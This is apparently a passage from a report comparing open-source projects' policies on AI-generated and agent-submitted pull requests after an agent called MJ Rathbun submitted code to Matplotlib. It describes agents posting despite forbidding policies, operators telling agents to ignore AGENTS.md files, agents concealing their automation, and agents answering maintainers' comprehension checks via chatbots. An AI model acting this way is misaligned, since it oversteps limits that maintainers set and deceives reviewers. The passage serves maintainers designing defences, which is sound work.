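NumPy, whose function the agent was trying to replace, similarly bans agents from writing and submitting code autonomously. Under its *AI Policy*, a person has to check the code and open the pull request. Contributors must also name the AI tools they used, explain how they used them and identify which parts are AI-generated, and the developers reject any pull request without this information. The developers want people to write their own comments too, reasoning that they can chat with a chatbot themselves if they want to.

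NumPy's AI policy has no visible connection with the MJ Rathbun case. The developers say they based most of the text on SciPy's policy, and a mailing-list thread, *Current policy on AI-generated code in NumPy* (2026), was already running on 6 February. The NumPy steering council had responded to the thread with a plan that included asking first-time contributors to introduce themselves and say how they use NumPy. A language model can invent a research project for such an introduction in seconds, though the request seems a friendly way to begin.

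silx is a Python library for data from synchrotrons (large X-ray sources). Its *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's policy but also forbids any use of AI on beginners' issues, tagged "Difficulty: Easy", because the point is for a human to learn by doing and this is "wasted on an AI". Shambaugh had used almost the same words in February, but the silx developers credit only NumPy, and two projects could easily have arrived at this argument separately.

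The Carpentries (2026), an organisation that teaches programming and data skills, rejects AI-generated solutions to good first issues and AI-generated comments on them. It also forbids contributions by agents, which it considers a security risk that removes the human from the loop. Its maintainers have a ready-made reply asking for human review or more justification, and an "Extractive" label for contributions that take too much of reviewers' time. They credit LLVM's policy, which predates the case.

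Python's core developers have no separate rule for agents or beginners' tasks. The person who submits a change is responsible for it and must be able to explain it in their own words. Maintainers may close unproductive pull requests, whether or not AI was involved, and block people who keep opening them. *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*, which announced these rules, says the developers wanted to protect reviewers from a flood of unreviewed output without discouraging useful tools.

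| Project | Date of the rules | Unattended agents | AI on beginners' tasks | Disclosure | Policy credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | June 2026 | Forbidden | AI-generated pull requests closed | Requested on the form | None |
| NumPy | After 6 February 2026 | Forbidden | No separate rule | Required | SciPy |
| silx | After NumPy's | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required | NumPy |
| The Carpentries | 6 May 2026 | Forbidden | Rejected | Required | LLVM |
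| Python | By mid-June 2026 | No separate rule | No separate rule | Optional | None |

Python's guidelines would have done the least to keep #31132 out. The change was small and harmless, so a maintainer following them would probably have reviewed it or asked for an explanation. The absent operator would have had to provide that explanation, since an agent can't be the responsible person.

SciPy's developers debated the *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, which would have barred first-time contributors from submitting AI-written code. That rule would have applied to MJ Rathbun's code regardless of the issue it addressed. One objection was that people made low-effort contributions long before language models, for instance by running a spelling checker over the code, and that maintainers could close all such contributions as low-effort without asking how they were made. Judging contributions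 only by effort would be simpler, but it wouldn't reserve a task for learners when an agent had done the work well.

Some projects went further. GDAL, a library for reading maps and other geographic data, already had an AI policy when Rouault (2026) proposed on 6 May, in *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy*, to limit the tools "drastically", based on the maintainers' experience with the first version. The maintainers adopted the revision on 18 May (Rouault, 2026, *Motion*). Biopython, a library for biological data, was moving towards a total ban. Cock (2026) circulated a draft on 22 June in *Generative AI policy for contributions to Biopython*, and by 2 July was waiting for other developers to approve it. Piotrowski (2026) had posted a link to Shambaugh's account in the same thread in April, admitting it might be off topic. So Biopython's developers knew about the case, but nothing in these messages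 shows that it changed their minds.

### What maintainers can block on GitHub

GitHub was giving maintainers more control over pull requests in the same week as the closing. On 14 February wide-midnight-78598 (2026), a programmer who had shared #31132 in a chat room the day before, posted a link to GitHub's plans and wrote, "They're finally opening up PR controls". The new settings let maintainers switch off pull requests for a repository or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has already given access. Four days was too short for GitHub to have built these settings in response to MJ Rathbun.

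Either setting would have blocked #31132, along with every beginner Shambaugh wrote the issue for. The settings suit a project that no longer wants outside code, or one that needs a few weeks without new pull requests.

GitHub's older interaction limits are temporary and somewhat more selective. Maintainers can use them to block accounts less than a day old, but the crabby-rathbun account was ten days old. A stricter limit admits only people who have contributed to the project before, which again excludes newcomers.

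Vouching might be a better compromise. Hoodline (2026) reported in February that some programmers were suggesting vouch systems, in which someone the project already trusts has to recommend a new contributor. At Matplotlib, a newcomer could perhaps get a recommendation in the incubator chat room. This requirement would have stopped MJ Rathbun unless somebody vouched for it. But it would give nervous beginners one more thing to ask for, and a persuasive agent could also ask for a recommendation.

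### Agents that ignore the rules or hide

All these rules except GitHub's settings depend on somebody reading them. Larson thought Matplotlib's policy was already clear in February and wrote that generative AI users had not respected it. If the agent or its operator never opened the guide, a stricter version would not have changed what happened on 10 February, though it would have prevented some of the argument afterwards.

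Other communities have had the same trouble with OpenClaw. People kept running OpenClaw agents on Libera.Chat, a chat network, although its policies forbade this, according to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). Several operators had written to the staff, and they seemed to know about the policy but believe that it didn't apply to their software.

Some projects therefore address the agent directly in AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents look for in a project's folder. The Apache Software Foundation recommends using it to tell agents not to publish anything without a named person's approval. It argues that telling a person to review the work doesn't stop the agent from posting, but "[t]elling the agent not to post does." In *PR descriptions being deleted*, Meurer (2026) similarly told the developers of SymPy, a Python algebra library, that people probably won't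 read the pull request form but an agent that opens it will. Nerves (2026), a project for building software for small devices, set out its policy in August partly to guide contributors' agents.

This might have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent copied Matplotlib's code before changing it, so an AGENTS.md file would have been in the copy. But Apache's claim is too strong, because an instruction doesn't take away an agent's ability to post. The operator's own instruction to check the context didn't keep this agent away from #31130. An operator can also tell an agent to ignore such files.

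A disclosure field might have saved Shambaugh from having to check the agent's website, since MJ Rathbun described itself as an AI agent in its posts and might well have answered truthfully. But the agent might never have seen the question. The developers of SunPy, a solar physics library, warn that their disclosure checklist may not appear when someone opens a pull request through GitHub's API, as many programs do. Contributors must then add it by hand, and the developers don't review the pull request until the checklist is complete.

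Disclosure works less well with people or agents that prefer to hide. At a May meeting of developers of RIOT, an operating system for small devices, one participant complained that "those who should do it, don't" and that it is annoying for everyone else (*2026.05 VMA*, 2026). A ban may make this worse. In *AI/LLM discussion thread*, erentar2002 (2026) praised Matplotlib's rules and would normally have favoured banning AI entirely, but feared that people would then use it in secret and reviewers wouldn't know which code to check most closely.

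One participant in *Call to ban AI commits*, a discussion among developers of the NixOS operating system, argued that a total ban is unenforceable but that maintainers can talk to contributors to test whether they understand their code. This would catch a person who had pasted in code without reading it, if they answered for themselves. In a written thread, they could paste the question into the same chatbot, and an agent would do so automatically. A video call would be harder to fake, but few maintainers would want to arrange one for a three-line change.

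If MJ Rathbun had used an ordinary name and an empty profile, it would have looked like many other newcomers. When Shambaugh closed the pull request, the account had not been active around the clock for long enough to show that it was automated.
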